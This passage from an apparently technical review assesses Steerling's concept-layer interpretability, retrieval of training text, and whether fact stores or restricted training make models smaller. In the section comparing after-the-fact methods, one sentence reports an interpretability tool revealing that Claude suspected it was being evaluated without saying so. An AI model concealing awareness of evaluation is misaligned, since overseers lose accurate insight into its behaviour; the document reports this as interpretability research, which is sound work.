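5. Coverage: the concepts account for at least a chosen fraction of the prediction, and the explanation reports the remainder.

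Nativeness, agreement and validity together make an explanation causally faithful, while interpretation and coverage make it semantically faithful.

### Whether the concepts affect the output

When Guide Labs released Steerling, simulus worried in a short, sceptical LessWrong comment (*simulus shortform*) that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable without giving the concepts any causal effect. The comment doesn't work out the argument, but it raises a fair question.

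Editing the concepts does change the output, as in the toy example of sport and law. But the residual fills in whatever the concepts miss, so without edits, Steerling's output is exactly what it would be if the finished concept layer were removed. The layer splits the prediction into parts without restricting it, and only training can make the model depend on the concepts.

Dropout on the residual encourages the model to rely on the concepts. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing the residual from the finished model changed performance only slightly on several standard tasks. This direct check is better evidence than the exact arithmetic. It largely answers the sceptic's worry for labelled and discovered concepts taken together, but it doesn't show how much the labelled ones contribute.

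Agreement has a precise definition. If $\Delta\ell_y$ is the observed change in a token's logit and $\hat{\Delta}\ell_y$ is the change that the explanation predicts, then

$$|\Delta\ell_y - \hat{\Delta}\ell_y| \le \xi$$

where ξ is the largest error allowed. For an edit made in the concept layer with the residual held fixed, the error is zero. In the toy example, the explanation gives sport a contribution of 1.80, and removing sport lowers the logit by 1.80. There is no such guarantee for steering, which adds the vector further down in the network and lets the layers above transform it. Nor does the guarantee extend to a whole paragraph, because each new word changes the input for the next prediction.

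Validity is harder to satisfy. Madsen and colleagues count an edit to a concept as valid if the activation stays within the range seen in training. Their first steering test did not meet this condition because they had not yet trained the model with added concept vectors.

The same condition applies to explanations of which prompt words mattered. Steerling computes these with integrated gradients, a method that replaces a word's vector with a blank one and then moves back to the original in small steps. At each step, it measures how sensitive the output is to the movement. The word's score is

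$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}(T_x - T_{\text{mask}})\cdot\nabla\ell_y^{(s)}$$

where $T_x$ is the word's vector, $T_{\text{mask}}$ is the mask's vector, $S$ is the number of steps and $\nabla\ell_y^{(s)}$ is the sensitivity of the logit at step *s*. Madsen and colleagues use the mask as the blank and describe the whole path as made up of states the model was trained on, but this is true only of its two ends. In training, a position held either a word or a mask, never a blend of 40 per cent of one and 60 per cent of the other. Masking the word outright and comparing the two outputs would meet the condition more fully.

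### Whether the labels fit

Madsen and colleagues track four scores, which bear mainly on interpretation and coverage. The table gives them at three points in Steerling's training.

| Score | After the main run | After the repair | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Known concept alignment (1–5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Concept contribution (0–1) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
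| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |

A concept's label should fit both the texts that activate the concept and the words the concept makes more likely. The concept loss measures the fit to texts by comparing activations with the labels on text held back from training. A loss of 0.002 is weaker evidence of a good fit than it looks, because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. In the annotator's test, chunks received about eight labels each. At that rate, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would also have a loss of about 0.002.

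Guide Labs gives a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2 per cent. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen chunk with the concept gets a higher activation than a randomly chosen chunk without it, so guessing would give 50 per cent. That is strong performance, but most concepts are rare. With eight labels per chunk, a typical concept occurs in about one chunk in 4,000. If the 96.2 per cent applies to that concept, then in a set of 4,000 chunks, around 150 unlabelled chunks would on average have a higher activation than the labelled one. Some of those may contain the concept anyway, because the figure measures agreement with the annotator's labels, and the annotator misses things.

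To measure known concept alignment, a program finds the tokens whose logits a concept's vector raises most, and Mistral-Small rates how well they match the concept's label and description. Its instructions give the example of academic publishers, for which "Penguin", "Wiley" and "ISBN" all count as relevant. A score of 3 means that some tokens fit but many are off topic, and 4 means that most fit, with minor noise. Steerling's average of 3.77 is respectable, but it doesn't show which concepts match their labels poorly.

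The judge had also named most of the concepts. Madsen and colleagues defend its use by citing their study in which people could often recognise a concept from a list of words. But those lists came from the labelled training text, not from the trained model's vectors, so the study supports this kind of test more than it supports this particular result.

The paper also notes that no loss directly rewards alignment, which would make alignment a sign that the structure emerged by itself. That holds for the main run, but the repair included steering practice with the express loss, which trains a concept's vector to promote its typical words. The small rise from 3.73 to 3.77 is therefore not independent evidence.

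Neither score combines the two sides. A publishing concept could raise all the right words and still activate on passages about something else.

### Leakage

A concept can also match its label but encode additional information, like the "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Mahinpei and colleagues described this problem, called leakage, in 2021. An explanation with leakage fails the interpretation condition even if it meets the other four.

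Graded activations make this easy. Suppose that "sports" has an activation of 0.95 in reports on women's teams and 0.85 in reports on men's, both of which mean that sport is clearly present. If a full unit of the concept's vector favours "she" over "he" by 10 logits, and the rest of the hidden state favours "he" by 9, then "she" leads by 0.5 in the reports on women's teams and "he" leads by 0.5 in the reports on men's. A reader who asks why the model wrote "she" will see a large contribution from "sports" and no mention of gender.

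The concept loss does little to prevent this. Lowering one activation from 0.95 to 0.85 raises that concept's penalty by about 0.11, but the loss averages over all 33,732 concepts, so it rises by only about 0.000003. Even a slight improvement in predicting a pronoun could outweigh that increase.

Teacher forcing had been the main protection against leakage, but Guide Labs phased it out during the repair and left it off during instruction training. The higher dropout on the residual also pushes the model to put useful information into the concepts, whether or not it matches their labels. Training for better coverage can therefore make the labels less accurate, and a rise in the concept contribution might partly reflect leakage.

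None of Steerling's four scores measures leakage directly. To test for it, a researcher could take passages that all have the label "sports" and train a small classifier to guess gender from the activation alone. If the classifier beat chance, the activation would contain information about gender. To tell whether the model used that information, the researcher could replace the varying activations with one fixed value and check whether the model's pronouns changed. Repeating this for thousands of labels and every sensitive attribute would be a lot of work, but someone who relies on a few concepts could test just those.

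There is evidence of leakage in CB-LLM, whose explanations of news stories included concepts that fitted a story's category but not the story itself. Its training encouraged this more explicitly than Steerling's does.

Rounding every activation to 0 or 1 would prevent the leak in the sports example, but it would discard real differences of degree, and a combination of many rounded concepts could still carry hidden information. Training the concept detector separately, as Koh and colleagues did, stops the final prediction from influencing the activations, but Guide Labs had already rejected this approach for a language model.

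### How much of the output the labels cover

Concept contribution measures coverage. For each predicted token, it compares the size of the concepts' contributions to the logit with the size of all the contributions:

$$\frac{|\hat{k}\cdot W_y| + |\hat{u}\cdot W_y|}{|\hat{k}\cdot W_y| + |\hat{u}\cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon\cdot W_y|}$$

As before, $\hat{k}$ is the labelled part of the hidden state, $\hat{u}$ is the discovered part, and ε is the residual. Steerling's score after the repair averaged 0.876 on held-out text.

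This score counts the discovered concepts in full, although they had no labels during training, so it does not measure the share of the output that people can understand. In the toy example, the labelled concepts contribute 1.85, the discovered ones 0.35 and the residual 0.05. The score is therefore 2.20 / 2.25, or 0.98, while the labelled share is 1.85 / 2.25, or 0.82.

Neither the results in the Steerling paper nor the text of the release post gives the labelled share separately. Guide Labs' *Steerling*, the guide to the published code, describes a plot that splits each token's logit into the three parts and includes a notebook that does the calculation, so anyone with a suitable graphics processor could work out the average. One of Guide Labs' small-scale tests suggests that the discovered share is substantial, because simplifying only the discovered concepts' vectors noticeably lowered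 the total contribution.

The score also uses absolute values, so it can be high even when the concepts' contributions cancel out. Suppose the labelled concepts add 2 to a logit, the discovered ones subtract 2, and the residual adds 0.25. The score is 4 / 4.25, or 0.94, but the final logit is 0.25, the same as the residual's contribution.

This matters most when the labelled and discovered parts overlap, which the independence loss is meant to detect. After instruction training, concept contribution rose to 0.893 while the independence loss nearly doubled. Madsen and colleagues present the higher contribution as an improvement. It may be one, but the score would also rise if the two parts overlapped and worked against each other.

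Madsen and colleagues argue that the loss only needs to detect linear relationships because a logit is a simple sum. If the two parts don't vary together, their contributions to a logit won't either. This supports using the loss to keep the contributions separate, but a low loss doesn't rule out information about sport in the discovered concepts, which could encode it non-linearly. A loss of 2.86 is worse than 1.55, but neither value can be converted into a percentage of shared information because the loss has no fixed upper limit.

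### Concepts that nobody named in advance

Steerling lets four times as many discovered concepts as labelled ones contribute at each token, so most concepts in a full explanation may be ones whose meaning someone had to work out afterwards.

Guide Labs names a discovered concept by looking at the tokens its vector promotes most. If these are mostly database commands, for example, the label might be "SQL Query Keywords". The company compared discovered concepts with labelled ones on a coherence score computed from the model's vectors. Labelled concepts mostly scored between 0.35 and 0.45, and discovered ones between 0.20 and 0.30. But a language model that was given the top tokens and assigned labels rated both groups similarly for crispness, at around 7 or 8 out of 10.

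The computed score probably deserves more weight here, because a language model can rate a concept highly for its neat label even when the concept itself is loose. The overlap between the two groups still suggests that many discovered concepts are as meaningful as the one for British spelling.

For these concepts, though, Steerling has much the same problem as an ordinary model with a sparse autoencoder. Someone has to guess each concept's meaning from examples, and a name based on the words it promotes can miss what makes it active. Guide Labs illustrates Steerling's advantage with a game in which readers match concepts to their top tokens. The game also includes randomly chosen neuron directions from three other models, which look like nonsense. Random directions are a weak baseline, and well-chosen autoencoder features would have made a fairer comparison.

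### Whether the scores improve with scale

A larger network has more capacity to hide information from a concept layer, so explanations could get worse as models grow. To test this, Madsen and colleagues trained series of smaller models with concept layers, some using diffusion and others predicting the next token. All four scores improved with the amount of computation used in training. They fitted each score with a curve of the form

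$$m(C) = e \pm A\,C^{-\beta}$$

where *C* is the computation, *e* is the value that the score approaches in the long run, and *A* and β set how far away it starts and how fast it gets there.

Computation alone fits the scores fairly loosely, explaining 49 to 75 per cent of the variation among the models. A second formula, which treats the numbers of parameters and training tokens separately, explains 62 to 94 per cent. Under this formula, larger models appear to be better at detecting concepts and keeping the two groups independent, while more training text appears to improve alignment. A builder with a fixed budget therefore can't optimise every score at once.

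Madsen and colleagues then used both formulas to predict Steerling's scores from the small diffusion models.

| Score | Predicted from computation | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Steerling after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

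The predictions for contribution and alignment are quite close, but the two formulas' predictions for independence miss in opposite directions. Steerling's independence loss was lower than the first formula predicted, and the paper's summary highlights this result. However, the second formula fits the small models better, and the loss was two and a half times what it predicted. After instruction training, the loss was higher than both predictions.

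The extrapolation is also long. The small models' computation budgets span about a thirtyfold range, and Steerling used roughly 250 times the largest of those budgets. Several of the fitted long-run values equal the best mathematically possible score, which Madsen and colleagues take to mean that the data don't yet show where improvement will level off.

In earlier tests, which used three model sizes and different measures, Ismail and colleagues found more modest improvements. Larger models detected concepts about as well as smaller ones, and each concept's influence was about as concentrated on a few words. Only independence clearly improved. Together, the earlier and later results are good evidence that the concept layer keeps working as models grow to eight billion parameters. It is much less certain that explanations keep getting better, and no one has tested whether people understand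 the larger models' explanations more easily.

### What happens before the concept layer

Even if every concept label scored perfectly, most of Steerling would remain unexplained. The concept layer holds about 4 per cent of the parameters and acts only at the last step, after 32 ordinary layers have processed the prompt and determined what the model will write.

Suppose someone asks how many pencils are in three boxes of twelve, and the model answers 36. The explanation might list an arithmetic concept and a school supplies concept, and how much each added to the logit for "36". It would not show whether the model multiplied, added twelve three times or recalled a similar problem. Someone would need to know this to check whether the model's method would work on the next question.

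Ismail and colleagues also apply integrated gradients to a concept's activation instead of a logit, to estimate which prompt words made the arithmetic concept active. A user can then trace the path from prompt words to concepts to output, but cannot see the computation that links the words to the concepts.

### What the retrieved training text can tell a reader

Steerling also provides passages from its training data alongside an answer. To find them, a program averages the model's hidden states over a chunk of the answer to get one vector of 4,096 numbers. A small network converts this to a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the program searches about 11 billion training chunks for the nearest matches.

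These passages resemble the answer, but nothing shows that they caused it. If Steerling writes that Napoleon was born in Ajaccio, the search may return an encyclopedia entry on his birth. But the model could have learned the fact from thousands of other sentences, and might have given the same answer without that entry in its training data. To establish the entry's influence, someone would have to retrain the model without it and compare the answers. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining, but Madsen and colleagues consider the calculation intractable at this scale.

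The paper explicitly claims only similarity between the training data and the output, not causation. Guide Labs has been less careful in its public posts. At the model's release, it wrote of tracing output to the training data that "drove" it, and a month later it referred to specific documents that had "shaped" a harmful answer. This wording could easily mislead someone deciding which documents to delete after such an answer.

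Even the similarity is not based entirely on Steerling's own representations. Madsen and colleagues say that retrieval is meaningful if it reflects how the model itself represents text, which is automatic when the same network produces both sets of vectors. In their system, the network behind the concept annotator produced the vectors in the index. The small converting network has to translate between the two sets, and its errors affect which passages appear.

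Madsen and colleagues tested the search with 1,000 chunks taken from the index. The search returned the chunk itself among the top ten results in 96.8 per cent of cases, which shows that compressing the index did little damage. But the test bypasses the converting network and doesn't measure whether people find the passages relevant to Steerling's answers. The feature is still useful for finding sources to check.

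### Whether after-the-fact methods can do as well

Some of Steerling's advantages don't require special training. A researcher can train a sparse autoencoder on an ordinary model's final hidden state and keep whatever it fails to capture as a residual. Every logit then splits exactly into contributions from the features and the residual, and removing a feature changes the logit by exactly the predicted amount. simulus described Steerling similarly, as a diffusion model with a sparse autoencoder before its output. The two approaches are about equal on nativeness and agreement at that last step.

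After-the-fact methods also have advantages. They work on existing models, researchers can apply them to any layer instead of only the last, and they aren't limited to a list of concepts written in advance. For example, Anthropic's natural language autoencoder revealed signs that Claude suspected it was being evaluated but didn't say so. A topic list drawn from web pages and textbooks might have no entry for that.

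Madsen and colleagues reply that an exact split is not enough. They argue that ordinary training does not encourage a model to organise itself around units that people recognise, so a method applied afterwards depends on such units happening to exist. Steerling's training rewards the model for forming them.

Their deeper argument concerns models that perform equally well but work differently inside. They cite studies showing that two models with nearly identical accuracy can have contradictory explanations, with the same feature counting for a prediction in one and against it in the other. Even a faithful explanation then describes only the model that a particular training run produced. Before training, Steerling fixes the labels and the method for calculating contributions, so explanations from every run would use the same vocabulary.

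A shared vocabulary makes training runs easier to compare, but it doesn't guarantee that their explanations agree. In two versions of Steerling, a concept called "sports" could contribute very different amounts to the same word. Their discovered concepts wouldn't even share names. Guide Labs could measure how much the explanations differ by training the same small model several times from different starting points and comparing the results.

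Madsen and colleagues write that a model trained for interpretability should be measurably more interpretable than one trained without it, but they report the four scores only for models with a concept layer, so this more basic comparison is also missing. A fair test would add a sparse autoencoder to an ordinary model of the same size, name the autoencoder's features using the same labelled text, and score both systems the same way. People could then use each system's explanations to predict the effects of edits, including those to concepts that matter in practice, such as manipulation or medical advice.

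## Measuring whether the system is smaller and what it costs

A system with explicit facts or concepts is smaller only if all its parts together take up less space than an ordinary model that does the same job, however accurate its labels are. To judge that, we need to estimate how much space facts take up inside an ordinary model.

### How much fact a parameter holds

Researchers measure in bits how much factual knowledge a model stores. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so a birthplace equally likely to be any of eight towns takes three bits. The bits of fact in real text are hard to count, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, with six randomly chosen facts about each. They used how well a model recalled the facts to calculate the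 fewest bits it could have stored.

The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. The 2-bit figure applied to every model size and design tested. At that rate, a model with seven billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which the paper roughly estimates is more than all the knowledge in English-language Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

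A model trained on ordinary web pages probably stores far less than 2 bits per parameter, because useless text in the training data reduces capacity. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of useless text for every useful one, the models' capacity for facts that appeared 100 times in training fell by a factor of 20. When they also put a special token in front of the useful text, capacity fell only by a factor of two.

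In *Does Your Model Generalize or Memorize*, Morris and colleagues (2025) measured memorisation of any text, including random strings of tokens. They trained hundreds of small models and compared the number of bits each one needed to represent a text with the number a better model needed. If the trained model needed fewer bits, it must have memorised the difference. Models with more parameters memorised more, which agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's claim that capacity depends on size.

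Hazy Research's *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (2025) constructs feed-forward networks that hold a chosen set of facts. Storing *F* facts takes a number of parameters proportional to *F* log *F*, which matches the theoretical minimum. A Transformer can learn to use such a network, and swapping in another network then replaces the facts. This is only a proof of concept, but it suggests that facts can be made replaceable while they are still stored in the parameters.

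### Why looking facts up escapes the limit

However efficiently a model stores facts, it eventually runs out of room. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, prove this by counting. A model with *P* parameters of *b* bits each has at most $2^{bP}$ possible settings, and it needs a different setting for every possible set of facts. If it has to memorise several attributes of *N* people, then

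$$P \ge \frac{N}{b}\sum_a \log_2 |V_a|$$

where $|V_a|$ is the number of possible values for attribute *a*. Their experiments used invented people with four attributes.

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 7 | 2.81 |
| Birth date | 16,800 | 14.04 |
| Address | 213 | 7.73 |
| Occupation | 100 | 6.64 |
| All four | – | 31.22 |

Describing one million such people takes about 31.2 million bits. At Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of 2 bits per parameter, a model would need about 15.6 million parameters to memorise them, and this number grows in proportion to the number of people. The small models that Houliston and colleagues trained were less efficient, needing about 8.14 more parameters for each additional fact to recall at least 95 per cent of the facts. The average fact here takes 7.8 bits, so they stored slightly less than 1 bit per parameter.

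A model that looks facts up in a database needs only enough parameters to query it and use the results. Houliston and colleagues describe a Transformer with at most eight layers that identifies the attribute a question is about, writes the matching query, copies the person's name into it and copies the returned value into its answer. Its size depends on the number of attributes, not the number of people, so the same network could serve a database of a thousand people or a billion.

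This proves that such a network exists, but not that training will find it. In the experiments, models trained to use a database of fewer than about 1,000 facts memorised it and failed on new databases. With more facts than that, they learned to write general queries, and the number of parameters they needed stopped growing.

The advantage of looking facts up is smaller when the facts are related. In the talk *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, which shares the paper's title, Odonnat (2026) presented tests in which a model needed fewer parameters to memorise correlated facts. He also reported that existing models lost some of their general ability when they memorised many new facts, while models that learned to look the facts up kept it and needed far fewer training steps.

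The theorem concerns the size of the model and leaves out the database. The million people's facts still have to be stored somewhere.

### Adding the fact store to the total

The largest LMLM, with 382 million parameters, wrote biographies almost as accurate as those of LLaMA2-7B. At two bytes per parameter, the LMLM's parameters take up 0.76 gigabytes and LLaMA2-7B's take up 14, about 18 times as much. But the LMLM also needs a store of 54.6 million triples, described in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025). If each triple takes 100 bytes, which is more than enough for an entry like (Napoleon, Birth Date, August 15, 1769), the store takes up about 5.5 gigabytes.

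Searching the store also requires a vector for each triple. Each vector has 384 numbers, which take up 768 bytes at two bytes per number. Compression can make the vectors much smaller. Guide Labs' index of Steerling's training text holds 11 billion chunks in about 808 gigabytes, or roughly 73 bytes per chunk. If the LMLM's vectors compressed equally well, the total would be as follows.

| Part | Gigabytes |
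|---|---|
| The LMLM's parameters | 0.76 |
| 54.6 million triples at 100 bytes each | 5.46 |
| Search vectors at 73 bytes each | 3.99 |
| Whole LMLM system | 10.21 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 14.00 |

On these assumptions, the whole system is about a quarter smaller than LLaMA2-7B. Without compression, the vectors alone would take up about 42 gigabytes, making the system more than three times as large as LLaMA2-7B. LLaMA2-7B might also be compressed to 7 gigabytes with little loss, since Allen-Zhu and Li found that storing each parameter in one byte did not reduce the amount of knowledge their models held. Storing the LMLM's parameters this way would save only 0.4 gigabytes.

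A fact store is unlikely to reduce the system's total size in bytes, because storing facts as text takes a lot of space. At 2 bits per parameter, the average fact in the worked example needs about four parameters, or 8 bytes, while a triple takes 100 bytes. Facts from Wikipedia have more varied values and would need more parameters. Each fact would also have to appear hundreds of times in training for a model to store it so compactly, and obscure facts rarely appear that often.

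The LMLM mainly saves fast memory and computation. An ordinary model uses all its parameters for every token, which takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter. That is about 0.8 billion operations per token for the LMLM and 14 billion for LLaMA2-7B. The program searches the store only when the model outputs a query for a fact, so the store can sit in cheaper memory. The lookups add some delay and extra tokens.

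The total size of KARLA, which connects existing models to a knowledge graph, must include the language model that its lookups use to choose between entities with similar names. Crespin and colleagues used one with 1.7 billion parameters, while the smallest model it assists has 0.6 billion. Together the two models take up 4.6 gigabytes, and the 109 million facts in YAGO would add 10.9 gigabytes at 100 bytes each. The total of 15.5 gigabytes is almost the same as the 16 gigabytes of an unaided Qwen3 with eight billion parameters, but KARLA with the 0.6-billion-parameter model answers questions about little-known entities far better.

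Preparing the training text also takes a lot of computation. For the LMLM, a Llama model with eight billion parameters rewrote about 3 billion tokens of text to include lookups. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating the text alone took about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so training the largest LMLM for eight passes over the text took about as many. However, the rewriting has to happen only once, and larger models could train on the same text.

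### The space a concept list takes up

A concept layer adds parameters without taking any away. Steerling has two rows of numbers for each of its 33,732 known concepts, one to detect the concept and one to represent it. Each row is as long as the hidden state, so the known concepts need

$$2 \times 4{,}096 \times 33{,}732 \approx 276 \text{ million}$$

parameters. The discovered concepts, which Guide Labs stores in a more compact form, add about 54 million. The total of 330 million is only about 4 per cent of Steerling, but it is almost as many parameters as the whole of the largest LMLM.

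The same list takes up a much larger share of a smaller model. The table shows some of the model sizes Madsen and colleagues trained, not counting the vocabulary vectors.

| Parameters without the concept layer | Parameters with it | Share taken by the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 9.2 million | 82.8 million | 89% |
| 86.5 million | 190.5 million | 55% |
| 401 million | 540 million | 26% |
| 1.51 billion | 1.72 billion | 12% |
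| 5.69 billion | 6.01 billion | 5% |

The concept layer takes up a smaller share of larger models because the list of concepts stays the same length. Doubling the length of the hidden state doubles the size of the concept layer but roughly quadruples the size of each ordinary layer. Madsen and colleagues expect the share to drop below 1 per cent in the largest models. A long, fixed list is therefore least suitable for the small models that people would most like to use on a phone or laptop.

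The low share in large models also depends on the list of concepts staying the same size, but Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts. One million known concepts in Steerling's present form would take about 8.2 billion parameters and double the size of the model. The compact form used for discovered concepts would avoid most of this growth, but it made small models somewhat harder to inspect.

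Labelling the training text took about one-fortieth as much computation as training Steerling. Running Guide Labs' 0.6-billion-parameter annotator over 1.5 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10²¹ operations by the rule of thumb above, while training Steerling took 7.6 × 10²².

### Whether concepts make a model worse

A concept layer could also make a model worse at predicting text, and a builder would then need a larger model or more training to make up the difference. To measure this, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models: ordinary next-token models, diffusion models, and a version of each with a concept layer.

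They gave each family four budgets of computation and trained four to six sizes of model at each budget. Smaller models saw more text, so that every run at a given budget used about the same amount of computation, including the work done by the concept layer. They then estimated the lowest loss possible at each budget and fitted a curve to the four results:

$$L(C) = a\,C^{\alpha}$$

where *C* is the computation and α describes how quickly the loss falls. With an α of −0.060, ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.060}$, or 0.87. A second formula estimated the floor, which is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The ranges in brackets are 90 per cent intervals.

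| Family | α | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that concepts impose a small, fixed penalty that does not grow with scale. Their results do support the claim that it does not grow, within the range they tested. Loss fell faster in the models with concepts, and the intervals for α don't overlap in either pair.

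The results are weaker evidence that the disadvantage of using concepts is fixed. If two curves have different values of α, the gap between them keeps changing as computation grows. If these curves were extrapolated, they would eventually cross, and the models with concepts would become better than the ordinary ones. Madsen and colleagues suggest, more plausibly, that the concept list takes up so much of the smallest models that it makes them worse, and that this effect fades as the models grow. The curves don't show how much of the disadvantage would remain once this effect was gone.

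The estimated floors are also hard to believe. They should mainly reflect how unpredictable the text is, and both members of each pair predicted the same kind of text. Yet adding concepts lowered the estimate by about 0.7 in both pairs. The intervals are very wide, especially for diffusion models with concepts.

For next-token models, the most efficient number of parameters grew in proportion to $C^{0.53}$ without concepts and $C^{0.62}$ with them. Ten times as much computation therefore called for a model about 4.2 times as large with concepts, compared with 3.4 times without them. Madsen and colleagues call the shift small, but the intervals don't overlap here either. The shift may be another effect of the crowded small models.

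The paper describes the experiment as covering three orders of magnitude of computation, but the budgets it lists span only a 17-fold range for the ordinary families and a 30-fold range for those with concepts.

Madsen and colleagues also used the small diffusion models with concepts to predict Steerling's loss. The better of their two formulas predicted 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72, which makes the perplexity about 12 per cent higher than predicted. This is fairly good for such a large extrapolation, but it compares Steerling only with smaller models that also use concepts. To measure how much the concept layer raises the loss at full size, Guide Labs would need an eight-billion-parameter diffusion model trained on the same text without the layer. No such model exists, so the layer's effect at that size is unknown.

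### Steerling against other models

Madsen and colleagues had no matched baseline, so they compared Steerling with published models of about the same size. The first table gives the average over seven benchmarks before instruction training. The third column excludes GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

| Base model | Average of seven | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 54.0 |
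| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.3 |

The six other models average 57.8, so Steerling is 6.2 points behind, or about 11 per cent. It beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek overall only because of GSM8K, where it scored 44.4 against their 13.1 and 17.4. The extra mathematics in Steerling's repair training probably accounts for much of that lead. On the other six benchmarks, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek both did slightly better on average.

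Steerling used less computation than most of these models, which counts in its favour. Madsen and colleagues say that every other model used 2 to 16 times as much, but also that Steerling beat models that used a comparable amount, so some must have used less than twice as much. The most similar model is LLaDA, which is also a diffusion model with eight billion parameters but has no concept layer. LLaDA scores about 10 points higher, but differences in training text, computation and design could explain that gap as easily as the concept layer could.

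Steerling fell further behind after instruction training. This comparison uses six benchmarks, four of which also appear in the first one.

| Instruction-trained model | Average of six |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 27.9 |
| Steerling-8B | 33.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 37.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 51.7 |
| LLaDA 8B | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 55.4 |

The other five average 45.4, which puts Steerling 11.8 points behind. Its largest deficit is on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where it scored 50.5 and LLaDA scored 88.5. Madsen and colleagues write that these results generally follow those for the base model and call Steerling competitive for its computation. That is generous, because the gap nearly doubled, although the change of benchmarks may explain some of the increase.

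The other models in both tables all date from 2023 to 2025, so neither table shows how Steerling compares with models from 2026. The comparisons show that a model with a concept layer can roughly match the weaker open models from 2023, but not whether it would have done better without that layer.

### Making a model smaller by teaching it less

A builder can also try to save parameters by limiting what a model learns. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained a model with five billion parameters on 88 billion tokens of text suitable for American elementary schools, from kindergarten to Grade 5. LittleLearner has no concept layer or fact store, but it shows what happens when a model's knowledge has known limits.

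The researchers started with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. They removed pages on which more than 5 per cent of the words were ones people typically learn after age 12. Classifiers then removed pages that were too advanced in other ways, and further filters removed algebraic notation and terms associated with higher grades. The filtering was deliberately strict. In a test on graded reading material, it rejected all passages above Grade 5 and about 65 per cent of the suitable ones.

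LittleLearner answers elementary science questions but does much worse on harder ones. It describes gravity as the force that pulls everything down, and Schrödinger's cat as "a cat with two faces". A model of the same size, trained the same way but on unfiltered text, identifies the cat as a thought experiment in quantum mechanics.

Li and colleagues also trained versions with 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters. At 0.6 billion, the model trained on restricted text did better on elementary mathematics than its unfiltered counterpart, but this advantage disappeared at larger sizes. They suggest that the smaller model did better because algebra and calculus did not take up its limited capacity. This is direct evidence that narrowing the range of knowledge can make a small model better at what remains.

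The restriction also kept LittleLearner's scores on Grade 8 mathematics near the bottom at all three sizes. Even with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the largest version solved fewer than half as many as the unfiltered model. Reinforcement learning helped only modestly beyond Grade 5, and it made no difference whether the practice questions were elementary or unfiltered. Worked examples in the prompt did not give the model the missing abilities either.

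LittleLearner lost skills and facts together, so it can't show what would happen to a model that lost only its facts. The LMLM is closer to that case, but its scores on general language tasks were so close to chance that they couldn't have revealed much damage. LittleLearner's failure to learn from examples still suggests a risk in shrinking a model by moving most of its knowledge into a store. The store could supply the formula for solving a quadratic equation, but a model that had never learned algebra might not be able to use it.
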